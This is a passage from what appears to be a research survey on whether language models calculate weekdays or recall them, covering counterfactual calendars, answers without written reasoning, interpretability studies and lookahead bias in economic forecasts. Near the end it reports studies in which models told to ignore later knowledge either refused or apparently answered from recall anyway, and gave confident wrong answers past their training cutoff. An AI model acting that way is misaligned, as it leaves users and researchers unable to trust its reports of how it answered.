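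A fine-tuned model might fail an everyday question because it never learned the rule, or because it learned to apply the rule only to sentences built like the training examples. If it can find the first weekday after the 15th of next month in a generated question but not in a colleague's email, it has failed to transfer the rule. If it gets both wrong, it probably does not know the rule. CivilTime-Bench does not put the same problem in both wordings, so we cannot tell from its averages which cause explains a particular failure.

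With fuller instructions but no examples or fine-tuning, Phi-4 got 45.0% of the everyday questions right, 8 points more than after fine-tuning. This suggests that the original model could already answer at least some of the questions, and that fine-tuning made it less able to do so.

Part of the gap comes from how the two sets were built. In the everyday set, the answers to 25 week-number questions are dates, whereas the training examples use labels such as "2020-W53". Another 25 questions, about the first day of a week, have no counterpart among the 10,000 generated ones. Even if Llama got all 50 wrong, leaving them out would raise its score only from 39.6% to 44.0%. Mistral gave no usable prediction for 68 of the 500 questions, which the benchmark counts as wrong. The scores on the generated set may also overstate the models' ability, because its week-number questions use selected dates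 around New Year and a fine-tuned model could remember some of the answers.

The drop is still large, and it is directly relevant to weekdays. A model that correctly answers "What day was 4 October 1941?" but fails when the date appears in a letter may have the same information available in both cases. Changing the wording tests how easily a model can use what it has learned, whether that is a rule or a stored pair of date and weekday.

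### Misreading, habit or added difficulty

A drop in accuracy may have causes other than reliance on recall. The model may have misinterpreted the new rule or applied the old one by default, or the altered task may be harder for it. Researchers have only partial ways to address each of these problems.

Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and a model that understands the rule will say that 10 follows 8. GPT-4 passed 90% of these checks but got only 38.6% of the sums right, so misreading the rule explains at most a small part of its errors. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, likewise asked GPT models for the next letter in each scrambled alphabet, and the models generally did well.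 A suitable check for the Monday question is to ask for the weekday of 2 January 2000, which is a Tuesday in the altered calendar and a Sunday in the real one.

A model that passes the check may still fall back on habit, because it can understand the premise and then lose track of it halfway through a long calculation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), accuracy fell when premises contradicted what the models had learned, from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the drop to recitation and cites the models' written reasoning as evidence.

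Wrong answers can help show which rules a model used. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3 adding 411 and 421200 in base 5 and answering 422211 instead of 422111. Ordinary addition would have given 421611, so the model had made a slip in base 5 rather than gone back to base 10. In the Monday question, a one-day slip gives Sunday or Tuesday, whereas the real calendar gives Saturday. If the question had made 1 January 2000 a Sunday, a model that answered Saturday could have been using the real calendar or miscounting by one day.

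Difficulty is the hardest of the three to rule out. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Webb, Holyoak and Lu raised the same objection about scrambled alphabets in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). Finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet means locating a place in a list. GPT-4 did better when it could count by running code, and they concluded that the model had trouble with counting rather than with analogies.

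Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, made the task as simple as they could. They drew rules at random from the 78,786 possible machines with three internal states that read letters and mark each one 0 or 1. The models were given 30 letters and the first 29 marks, and had to supply the last mark. Models up to GPT-5 did worse than a program that finds an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and copies what came next. Complexity can hardly be the reason, but the models had to infer the rule from examples, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they apply a rule that the question states.

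Weekday questions can be matched in difficulty more closely than any of these tasks. A researcher can ask the same question seven times, stating that 1 January 2000 was a Monday, then a Tuesday, and so on. Only the Saturday version is true. For a model that counts from the stated date, all seven versions are equally hard because they need the same count. If a model is far more accurate on the Saturday version, it must be relying on stored information about the real calendar, either date–weekday pairs or codes.

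Equal scores on all seven would be less conclusive, because a model could still recall the real weekday and shift it. Abolishing 29 February makes this much harder, since the size of the shift then depends on how many leap days lie between the date and 1 January 2000, which stays a Saturday. 4 October 1945, for example, becomes a Wednesday instead of a Thursday, and a model that recalled "Thursday" would have to count 13 leap days to correct it. 4 October 1941 would not work for this test, because 14 leap days separate it from 2000 and removing exactly two weeks leaves it a Saturday.

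## Computing a weekday without written steps

Very short answers are evidence of recall only if a model can't do the arithmetic without writing it down. Recent work on latent computation, which happens inside the network without written steps, tests that assumption. Some researchers make models answer immediately and measure how often they are right, while others intervene in the network while it computes.

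### Sums answered at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models randomly generated sums and told them to reply with nothing but a number. Each sum had five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means "divide and round down". The answer is 2,034. Hardly any of these sums can have appeared in training text, so a model that gets many of them right must be calculating. Claude Opus 4.5 got 47% right.

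The code formula for 4 October 1941 is about as long. It takes six operations (a quarter of 41, four additions and a remainder), and the numbers are much smaller. A model would also have to retrieve the month code and the century number, but one that can do nearly half of Greenblatt's sums should be able to do the arithmetic.

Greenblatt also tried adding text that contained no information useful for solving the sum. One version of the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 100 after the sum, and another gave the sum ten times.

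| Model | Sum given once | Sum followed by filler | Sum given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Filler can help because the extra tokens let the network do more calculation before it has to answer, although they don't add layers. Every token passes through the same fixed stack of layers, and its processing can use results from earlier tokens.

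The extra text might also help by changing how the model responds to the prompt. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with either counting or meaningless Latin as the filler, and to 50% with rows of dots, so the filler's content made little difference. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the content does matter for some models, and that different models benefit from different fillers. The paper takes the gains as evidence of hidden computation but says it is unclear what procedure the models carry out.

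For weekdays, the most relevant model in the table is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger relative of the Qwen3 models that Han and Liu tested. It got only 16% of the sums right, and extra text did not help. The smaller Qwen3 models probably can't do six operations on two-digit numbers reliably without writing out the steps, but they might still manage a weekday formula, since most of its numbers are below ten.

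Nobody appears to have tried filler or repetition on weekday questions, though it would be easy. If giving the date ten times raised a model's weekday score but didn't change its score on single facts, such as people's birth years, the model would probably be calculating at least some of the weekdays.

Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, but more slowly than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) With written reasoning, that length doubled every 182 days on software tasks. Without it, doubling took about twice as long, with a range of 246 to 387 days across subjects. Redwood Research acknowledges that some of its questions test factual recall, so part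 of the improvement may come from models knowing more.

### Chains of facts

A model that starts from an anchor must retrieve facts and then combine them. Greenblatt tested this ability in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. It has to retrieve 86 and then use it to retrieve radon before it writes anything. Greenblatt chose the questions so that a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

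On two-fact questions, GPT-4 got 10% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-fact questions, the scores were 4%, 7% and 34%, and on four-fact questions every model was at or near chance. The Opus and Gemini scores are with filler text. Without it, Gemini got 46% of the two-fact questions right. Gemini's results are slightly uncertain because nobody outside Google can switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

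Accuracy depended heavily on the structure of the question. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium (92) plus the age at which Euler died (76). Opus 4.5 got 86% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36%.

The likely reason is that a model can retrieve two numbers at the same time and then add them, but it must have the sum before it can look up the element. By then, few layers may be left for retrieving another fact. Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt contained the necessary tables and repeated them along with the question, so chaining steps was not itself the difficulty.

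Calculating a weekday from an anchor for the year takes a similar combination of steps. For 4 October 1941, a model could retrieve that 1941 began on a Wednesday and that 4 October comes 276 days after New Year's Day, which is 39 weeks and three days. The weekday of New Year's Day depends only on the year, and the 276 depends only on the day and month (plus whether it is a leap year), so the model could retrieve both at once. Three days after Wednesday is Saturday. The addition resembles Greenblatt's easier questions. Turning the result into a weekday is a lookup, as in the harder ones, but among seven very common names instead of more than a hundred elements. The whole task should therefore be easier for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro than naming an element from a sum.

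Counting back from Pearl Harbor takes more sequential steps, because the model must select 7 December 1941 as its anchor before it can retrieve that date's weekday or calculate the distance to 4 October. If models use anchor dates in direct answers, the anchors are more likely to be the starts of years than famous dates.

Smaller models may not manage even two dependent steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years, and every model answered at least 99% of direct questions correctly. When the answer depended on an intermediate person, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first. According to the paper, larger models with more training may do better.

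### Looking inside the network

Scores like these measure what a model can do without writing, but not how it does it. To learn how, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it produces at each layer for each token. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 of them per token at each layer, which we can picture as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers, and several directions together form a subspace.

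A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to predict something, such as the month mentioned in a question. If the probe predicts the month accurately, the activations contain information about the month.

Ablation removes part of the activations, for example by setting some neurons to zero or erasing a direction. If the answers get worse, the model depended on the removed part in some way.

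Patching copies activations from one question into another. Suppose a model is asked "What day is five days after Thursday?", and researchers copy in the activations that represent the number from "What day is two days after Monday?". If these are the right activations, the model's answer should change to Saturday, two days after Thursday. Patching is usually more informative than ablation because researchers can check for a specific new answer, while a drop in accuracy after ablation could have many causes.

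### Three days after Friday

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues applied this patch to Llama-3.1-8B and got the predicted weekday 81% of the time. They asked the model for the weekday one to fourteen days after each day of the week. It got 92% right for one to seven days and 51% for eight to fourteen.

Experiments show the steps the network takes to answer a question such as "What day is three days after Friday?". At about layer 15 of 32, it copies the number to the last token of the question, and the weekday arrives there by layer 18. Neurons in layer 18 then combine the two, and later layers turn the result into the name of a day. Just before those neurons act, researchers can swap the weekday or the number separately, and the answer changes as predicted more than 98% of the time. They can't swap either one cleanly just after the neurons act, but they can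 swap the answer as a whole.

The neurons do ordinary addition. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Copying results this way gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. The reverse also worked. When the result of "six months after August" was copied into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases.

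When the model calculates weekdays, Monday behaves like 5 rather than 1, so Friday behaves like 9. Three days after Friday is 12, which is seven more than Monday's 5, so the answer is Monday. Feucht and colleagues call this part of their results messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's explanation of its own research, describes how the neurons add. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. On circles of 2, 5 and 10, 17 has positions 1, 2 and 7. To add 6 and 8, the model adds their positions on each circle separately, and the resulting positions together identify 14. The model mainly uses the same three circles for weekday questions, so it isn't adding on a circle of seven.

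Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The table shows the model's accuracy with these neurons set to zero and with all the others in the layer set to zero.

| Task | Unaltered model | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other layer-18 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, 1–12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
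| Hours, 1–24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

These results show that Llama mostly does not rely on memorized answers to the 49 weekday questions in the first row, since looking up an answer should hardly require its addition neurons. But 41% accuracy is well above the 14% expected from guessing, so other parts of the network must contribute, and some of the remaining correct answers could be memorized.

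Most of the errors came from questions that run past the end of the week. With Monday counted as 1, the model got 95% right when the sum was at most 7, but only 65% when it was larger. For month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had often added correctly. The correct sum (here 30) turned up in 63% of patches. The model made its mistake when converting the sum to a month, a step that the study does not explain.

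Because of this weakness, Llama probably could not find the weekday of 4 October 1941 by adding 276 days to Wednesday. It would need to have the remainder of 276 divided by 7, which is 3, ready before adding, as a person who uses month codes does.

The study also suggests how near misses could arise without written arithmetic. Two of the 28 neurons track whether a sum is odd or even. When the researchers set only these two to zero in month questions, the model became less confident in the right month and more confident in the months next to it. If the same signal were weak in a weekday question, the answer could easily be one day off.

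Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently, and they did not test counting backwards. Even in Llama, accuracy depended on the wording of the question, and it was only 41% when the question asked about a deadline a few days away.

### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several models represent the seven weekdays as points around a circle, in calendar order. A model could use this circle to find the day three days after Friday by moving three-sevenths of the way around it from Friday.

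The circle affects the answers. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues moved the point for the weekday in the question to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that word's activations with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations for that word.

Arranging the weekdays in a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic. GPT-2 also arranges them this way, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31.

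In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle appears at the point where the question names the weekday. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had done the addition. The model also does worst on questions that cross the end of the week, whereas the step from Sunday to Monday should be no harder than any other if the model were rotating around a circle. The circle seems to represent the day named in the question, and the network then does the addition another way. Changing the circle would still change the answer, as Engels and colleagues found, because it changes one of the numbers being added.

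The ring of weekdays may behave more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) tested whether positions between the weekdays mean anything. They moved the activations for a weekday around the ring in equal steps, starting near the beginning of the network. The model's output barely changed near each weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next.

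The gaps between weekdays don't represent the time of day or uncertainty about the day. Engels and colleagues had seen the time of day shift activations towards a neighbouring day, such as late Monday towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw this too, but the shifts were at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. As sentences made it less clear whether a flight left on Monday or Tuesday, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

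These findings are limited because part of the pattern comes from the weekday names among the model's possible outputs, and because a concept with only seven values is more likely than most to look discrete. They still suggest that a model that outputs Friday instead of Saturday has probably selected the wrong day, rather than made a small error on a continuous scale. It may have recalled the wrong entry or calculated the wrong sum, and the geometry doesn't show which.

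### Days between two dates

Probes can mislead in the same way as shapes. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June (99). Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, got 42% right. A probe could recover a date's position in the year almost perfectly from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to count the days.

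When Fadnavis and colleagues erased the directions that the probe used, accuracy fell only from 39.5% to 38.9%. They then searched the same layer for the four-dimensional subspace whose removal would lower accuracy most. Erasing that subspace reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%, whereas erasing four random dimensions lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The probe's directions were almost perpendicular to this subspace, as would be expected of two subspaces picked at random, because nearly all small subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space are close to perpendicular to each other. Erasing the corresponding subspace in three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points.

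Fadnavis and colleagues selected the subspace for the damage that removing it does, so a large drop is unsurprising. After the ablation, the model's answers no longer began with a readable number, so the fall to zero does not show that it counted the days wrongly. Some of the features most closely aligned with the subspace respond to forms of the verb "to be", so the subspace may partly represent how the question is phrased.

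However, the ablated model still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly, and its accuracy on 80 questions about taking items away fell only from 37.5% to 27.5%, so the ablation did not simply break the model. The subspace matters especially for questions about durations, even if it doesn't do the counting itself.

Erasing the probe's directions had only a small effect, which shows only that the model did not need those particular directions. The same information might be available in other directions, or later layers might retrieve it again from the words of the question.

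A probe can decode a date from a model's activations even if the model does not compute with it. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe recovered dates almost as well before training (R² = 0.956, where 1 is perfect) as after it (0.998). The untrained network could not have been using the dates to calculate, but they were in its input, and even random layers preserve much of their input.

A decoded weekday would be more interesting because the question doesn't contain it, but the model could have either recalled or calculated it. The model also might not use it to produce the answer.

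Fadnavis and colleagues offer some evidence about how the counting works. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and they found some that link dates about 30 or 61 days apart, roughly one or two months. They found none that link dates seven days apart. When they disabled the ten most important heads together, accuracy fell by 17 points. Counting in months is a reasonable way to work out a duration, but it doesn't give the weekday of a date.

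### An experiment on full dates

These studies cover counting a few days from a named weekday and counting the days between two dates. They don't explain how a model names the weekday of a full date such as 4 October 1941, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of that task.

The simplest experiment would reuse the 28 addition neurons. A researcher would first check that Llama-3.1-8B can name the weekdays of full dates without written steps, and then set those neurons to zero. Accuracy should fall sharply if the model adds an offset to an anchor or adds codes, but should change little if it has a stored entry for each date. If the model could still name the weekday of 7 December 1941 but not of 9 December 1941, it might be recalling the famous date and calculating the other. An unchanged score would be less conclusive than a drop, because the model could be adding with different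 neurons.

Patching could test more directly for a stored anchor, but copying the activations for "1943" into a question about 4 October 1941 would not be enough. A model with an anchor for each year would answer Monday because 1943 began two weekdays later than 1941, and a model with stored entries would give the same answer by looking up 4 October 1943.

To separate the two, the researcher needs activations that represent "a year that begins on a Friday" without representing any particular year. The researcher could look for a subspace that depends on the starting weekday and average the activations within it over many non-leap years that began on a Friday, such as 1937, 1954 and 1999, then replace the corresponding part of the activations for 1941 with this average.

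| Date | Real weekday | Prediction for an anchor plus a count | Prediction for stored entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1941 | Saturday | Monday | Saturday, or no consistent change |
| 7 December 1941 | Sunday | Tuesday | Sunday, or no consistent change |
| 9 December 1941 | Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday, or no consistent change |

The average doesn't identify a year, so it can't lead the model to a stored entry for another date. If the model's answer for every date in 1941 moved two weekdays later, including dates the researcher had not used to find the subspace, the model must have been combining a value for the year with a value for the day and month. A model that uses codes would respond the same way once it had added up its codes for the year, so this experiment could not distinguish codes from anchors.

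The controls should include averages over years that began on different weekdays, and these averages should not shift the answers consistently. The researcher should also count how often the model gives the predicted weekday, not just how often its answer changes.

A test for calculation shouldn't require the anchor to become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studied questions that chain several facts and found that the final answer to a four-step question could be decoded from Llama 3 at an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact. A probe might therefore detect "Saturday" at an earlier layer than "Wednesday", even in a model that used Wednesday to calculate Saturday.

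The experiment needs a model whose internals anyone can inspect and that is usually right without written reasoning. Gemma-4-31B-it, which got 73% of Han and Liu's weekdays right when answering directly, would be a good candidate.

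## What a correct weekday shows about a reasoning test

Most people who test a model on dates never look inside it. They ask for some weekdays, count the right answers, and take a high score as a sign that the model can reason about dates. The inference runs like this:

1. The model names the right weekday for most of the dates in the test.
2. It could not do that without applying the rules of the calendar.
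3. So it applies those rules.
4. So it will also be right about other dates, and about other questions that depend on the same rules.

Step 2 is false because, for years that the training text covers well, a model can also get weekdays right from stored pairs of dates and weekdays. Step 3 does not follow without step 2. Step 4 can be false even if step 3 is true. For example, a model that adds weekday codes applies calendar rules, but those codes would not help it work out a position in an eight-day cycle.

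Bayes' rule shows how much a score is worth as evidence:

odds of computation after the test = odds before × P(score if the model computes) / P(score if it recalls)

Suppose a model that computes would get 90% of twentieth-century weekdays right, and so would a model that recalls. The ratio is then 1 whatever the score, and a thousand questions leave the odds where they were. For dates in the 2700s, a model that only recalls has to guess, with one chance in seven. Each right answer now multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ (1/7) = 6.3, and ten in a row multiply them by about 100 million. (A model that subtracted 800 years from 4 October 2741 and recalled the weekday for 1941 would count as computing.)

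A low score is ambiguous too, since the Qwen3.8 models failed on sexagenary days in direct answers but mostly succeeded in writing.

### New questions with old answers

Test designers worry about contamination, which means that the test questions and their answers appear in the training text. To avoid this, they write new questions, keep them secret, or search the training text for copies. These precautions don't help with weekday questions. "My grandmother was born on 17 April 1901. What day of the week was that?" may be a new question, but the newspapers of that Wednesday printed the date with its weekday.

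Economists have drawn the same distinction. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) contrast the leak of particular texts into training data with a more general problem, in which a model has learned from other training text how events turned out and can use that knowledge on a document it has never seen.

So a test needs new answers as well as new questions. This is easy in arithmetic, because hardly anyone has written down the product of two random eight-digit numbers. But there are only 73,414 dates between 1900 and 2100, few enough for a model to store, so picking random dates from that range does not make the answers new. The researcher has to use dates further in the future or change the calendar.

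### A test procedure

The tests proposed in earlier sections are more informative together than separately. The table lists the result expected from each route. All the tests use direct answers, except where the table mentions reasoning.

| Test | Stored date–weekday pairs | An anchor for each year, plus a count | A full day count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare dates from the same years | Better on common dates | About equal | About equal |
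| Dates from 2101 to 2200 | About 1 in 7 right | About 1 in 7 right | Nearly as good as for recent years |
| Eight-day cycle with an anchor supplied | About 1 in 8 right | Right only for dates near the anchor | About as good as for weekdays |
| No 29 February, with 1 January 2000 still a Saturday | The real weekday | The real weekday, at least in ordinary years | The weekday in the altered calendar |
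| Reasoning allowed | Little gain | Fewer slips, but no gain in years without an anchor | A gain on every kind of date |
| Internal signal for the year's first weekday replaced | No consistent change | Every date in the year shifts equally | No consistent change |

Weekday codes do not fit any one column. They should work as well for 2150 as for 1950, but they have the seven-day week and the real leap years built in. They therefore fail when a test uses an eight-day cycle, and they still give the real weekday when a test removes 29 February.

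A researcher can use the exact McNemar test to compare direct answers with reasoning on the same dates, as Han and Liu did for their own comparisons. The test excludes dates that both settings get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the remaining dates split between the two settings more unevenly than expected by chance.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model 200 questions of each kind, first requesting direct answers and then answers with reasoning.

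| Questions | Direct answers right | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Common dates, 1950–2020 | 92% (87–95%) | 98% (95–99%) |
| Rare dates, 1950–2020 | 89% (84–93%) | 97% (94–99%) |
| Dates from 2101 to 2200 | 19% (14–25%) | 92% (87–95%) |
| Eight-day cycle | 15% (11–21%) | 89% (84–93%) |
| No 29 February | 12% (8–17%) | 85% (79–89%) |

The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which show roughly what true accuracy the score is compatible with. For a share p of right answers to n questions, with z = 1.96, the limits are

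[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

An ordinary benchmark might contain only the first two kinds of question and ask for direct answers. The model would then get 362 out of 400 right, or 90.5% (87–93%). More questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model got its answers.

The direct score for 2101 to 2200 is barely compatible with guessing, and the score on the eight-day cycle is easily compatible with it. The model got 48 of 50 extra questions right (87–99%) when the date came three days after the anchor, so it did understand the eight-day cycle. On the calendar without 29 February, it gave the real weekday for 156 of the 200 dates, so it was using the real calendar and not guessing.

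The gap in accuracy between common and rare dates is three points, but its 95% interval runs from −3 to +9 points, so the researcher can't exclude a modest advantage for common dates. The test would need nearly 600 dates of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 92% and 87%.

The direct answers best fit a method that uses an anchor for each year. A method that uses weekday codes should have done better on dates from 2101 to 2200. However, a table of stored date-weekday pairs would give much the same scores as the anchors if it covered rare dates almost as well as common ones. Replacing the internal signal for the year could help to distinguish the table from the anchors.

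With reasoning, the model passes all the tests. On the rare dates, 18 answers were right only with reasoning and 2 only without it. A split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. This model can reason about dates, but the 90.5% was not evidence of that, because the model produced those answers some other way.

### Recalled economic data

The same mistake can do more harm in economic forecasting. Economists often test a model's forecasting by giving it the information available on some past date and asking what happened next. If the model's training text covers the months that followed, it may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

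Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured recall on its own by giving GPT-4o only the name of an economic series and a date, and asking for the value. They put the model's training cutoff at October 2023.

| Series | Average error, January 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Growth of US GDP | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
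| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

Only six quarters of GDP data fall after the cutoff, but the post-cutoff S&P 500 figure covers 292 trading days. On those days the model's answers were on average 16.8% too low, as one would expect if it repeated old levels while the market rose.

A poorly chosen measure can hide this collapse. When the prompt also gave the S&P 500's two previous closing values, the model's average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index rarely moves far in a day, so repeating the previous close gives a small error. But the model got the direction of the change right on 81% of days before the cutoff and only 54% after it.

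Recall of economic data is not always this good. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled inflation and unemployment fairly accurately back to the Second World War but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth. It also mixed the first published GDP estimates with later revisions. Weekdays should be easier to recall in this respect, since their values don't get revised.

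Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that researchers cannot measure a model's forecasting skill from past data without additional assumptions. They want to know what the model would have predicted if its training had stopped at the date of the forecast, but they can only question a model that was also trained on later text. A right answer may come from good forecasting or from memory, and a wrong answer may come from bad forecasting or from imitating the mistaken forecasts of the time.

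The proof concerns only certainty, so patterns of errors can still make one explanation more likely than another. Data from after the training cutoff are more useful, but economists have to wait for them, and a few quarters are not enough to distinguish skill from memory. Researchers who study weekdays don't have to wait, because they already know the correct weekday for every date in 2150.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

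One easy remedy is to tell the model not to use later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for quarterly GDP growth from 1990 to 2023. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, or in both. The table shows how often the model's figure was on the correct side of 2.5%, counting only the quarters for which it gave a figure.

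| Where the instruction appeared | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Answers and refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 and 1 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 and 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 and 38 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system prompt, and it mostly led to refusals when it appeared in the user's message. The few remaining answers were less accurate, but the model may have recalled the figures and answered as if it had not. For the same reason, if a model were told to work out a weekday without using its memory, its answer would show little about whether it had done so.

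Removing identifying details does not reliably prevent recall either. When researchers masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements of companies' earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year in 93% of cases.

### The same figures with a false date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore what it knows from after a given date. One prompt says that today is 15 May 2005, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, forbids any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt gives the same figures but says that today is 15 February 2030. A model that obeys should produce the same range of forecasts for both prompts. If the model uses what it has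 read about 2005 and 2006, that should improve only the forecasts made with the true date.

Changing a rule of the calendar should change a model's answer, but changing the date here should not.

Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and drew 100 forecasts for each prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed in forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The models usually described the start of a recession when given the figures for November 2008 with their true date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation when the same figures were dated 2030.

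The models might also have reacted to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers let the models use knowledge up to August 2025 and tried future dates as late as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between true and false dates, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. The researchers warn that neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a model used later information. They chose models without extended reasoning to save time, so reasoning models might do better.

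Two other papers measure the effect of later text more directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how strongly a model recalls what happened to a company by adding up the probabilities it gives to "up" and "down" as the first token of its answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average of this sum fell sharply in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

*DatedGPT* (2026) uses a series of models whose training text stops at successive years. For predicting share returns from a year's headlines, it compares a model whose text ends the year before with the latest model, whose text may include what happened next. For a model called PIT-4B, the later text added a premium of 40.1 basis points (0.4 of a percentage point).

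Such a series would also work for testing weekdays. Suppose the 2010 and 2020 models did equally well on dates in 2005, but the 2020 model did better on dates in 2015. The most likely reason would be the extra text about 2015, since a model that computed weekdays would not need it. However, these models are much smaller than commercial models, a drawback Crane and colleagues note about earlier models of this kind.

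### When recall is good enough

For someone who wants the weekday of 4 October 1941 for a family history, the answer "Saturday" is equally useful whether the model recalls or calculates it. Recall may even be safer, since counting thousands of days offers many chances for error. People also rely on memory when they use Conway's method, remembering the doomsday for the century instead of working it out from 1582.

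When the training text no longer covers a date, the model may get the weekday wrong but answer just as confidently. In the forum test described earlier, GPT-4o mini gave wrong weekdays only for future dates, and it couldn't reply that it didn't know because the program accepted only the name of a weekday. People who schedule meetings, deliveries and interviews mostly need future dates, many of them after the training cutoff.

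Economic data show the same danger. When asked for the level of the S&P 500 on trading days after its cutoff, GPT-4o declined for 62 days and answered for the other 292, with the average error of 17% reported above. Its stated confidence was almost unrelated to the size of the error (r = −0.10). Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave estimates for quarters as late as 2027, although Crane and colleagues had told it always to produce an answer.

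### Date functions and supplied weekdays

A scheduling program can avoid the problem by using a date function, which most programming languages provide. Either the program gets the weekdays from the function and puts them in the prompt, or the model calls the function when it needs a weekday.

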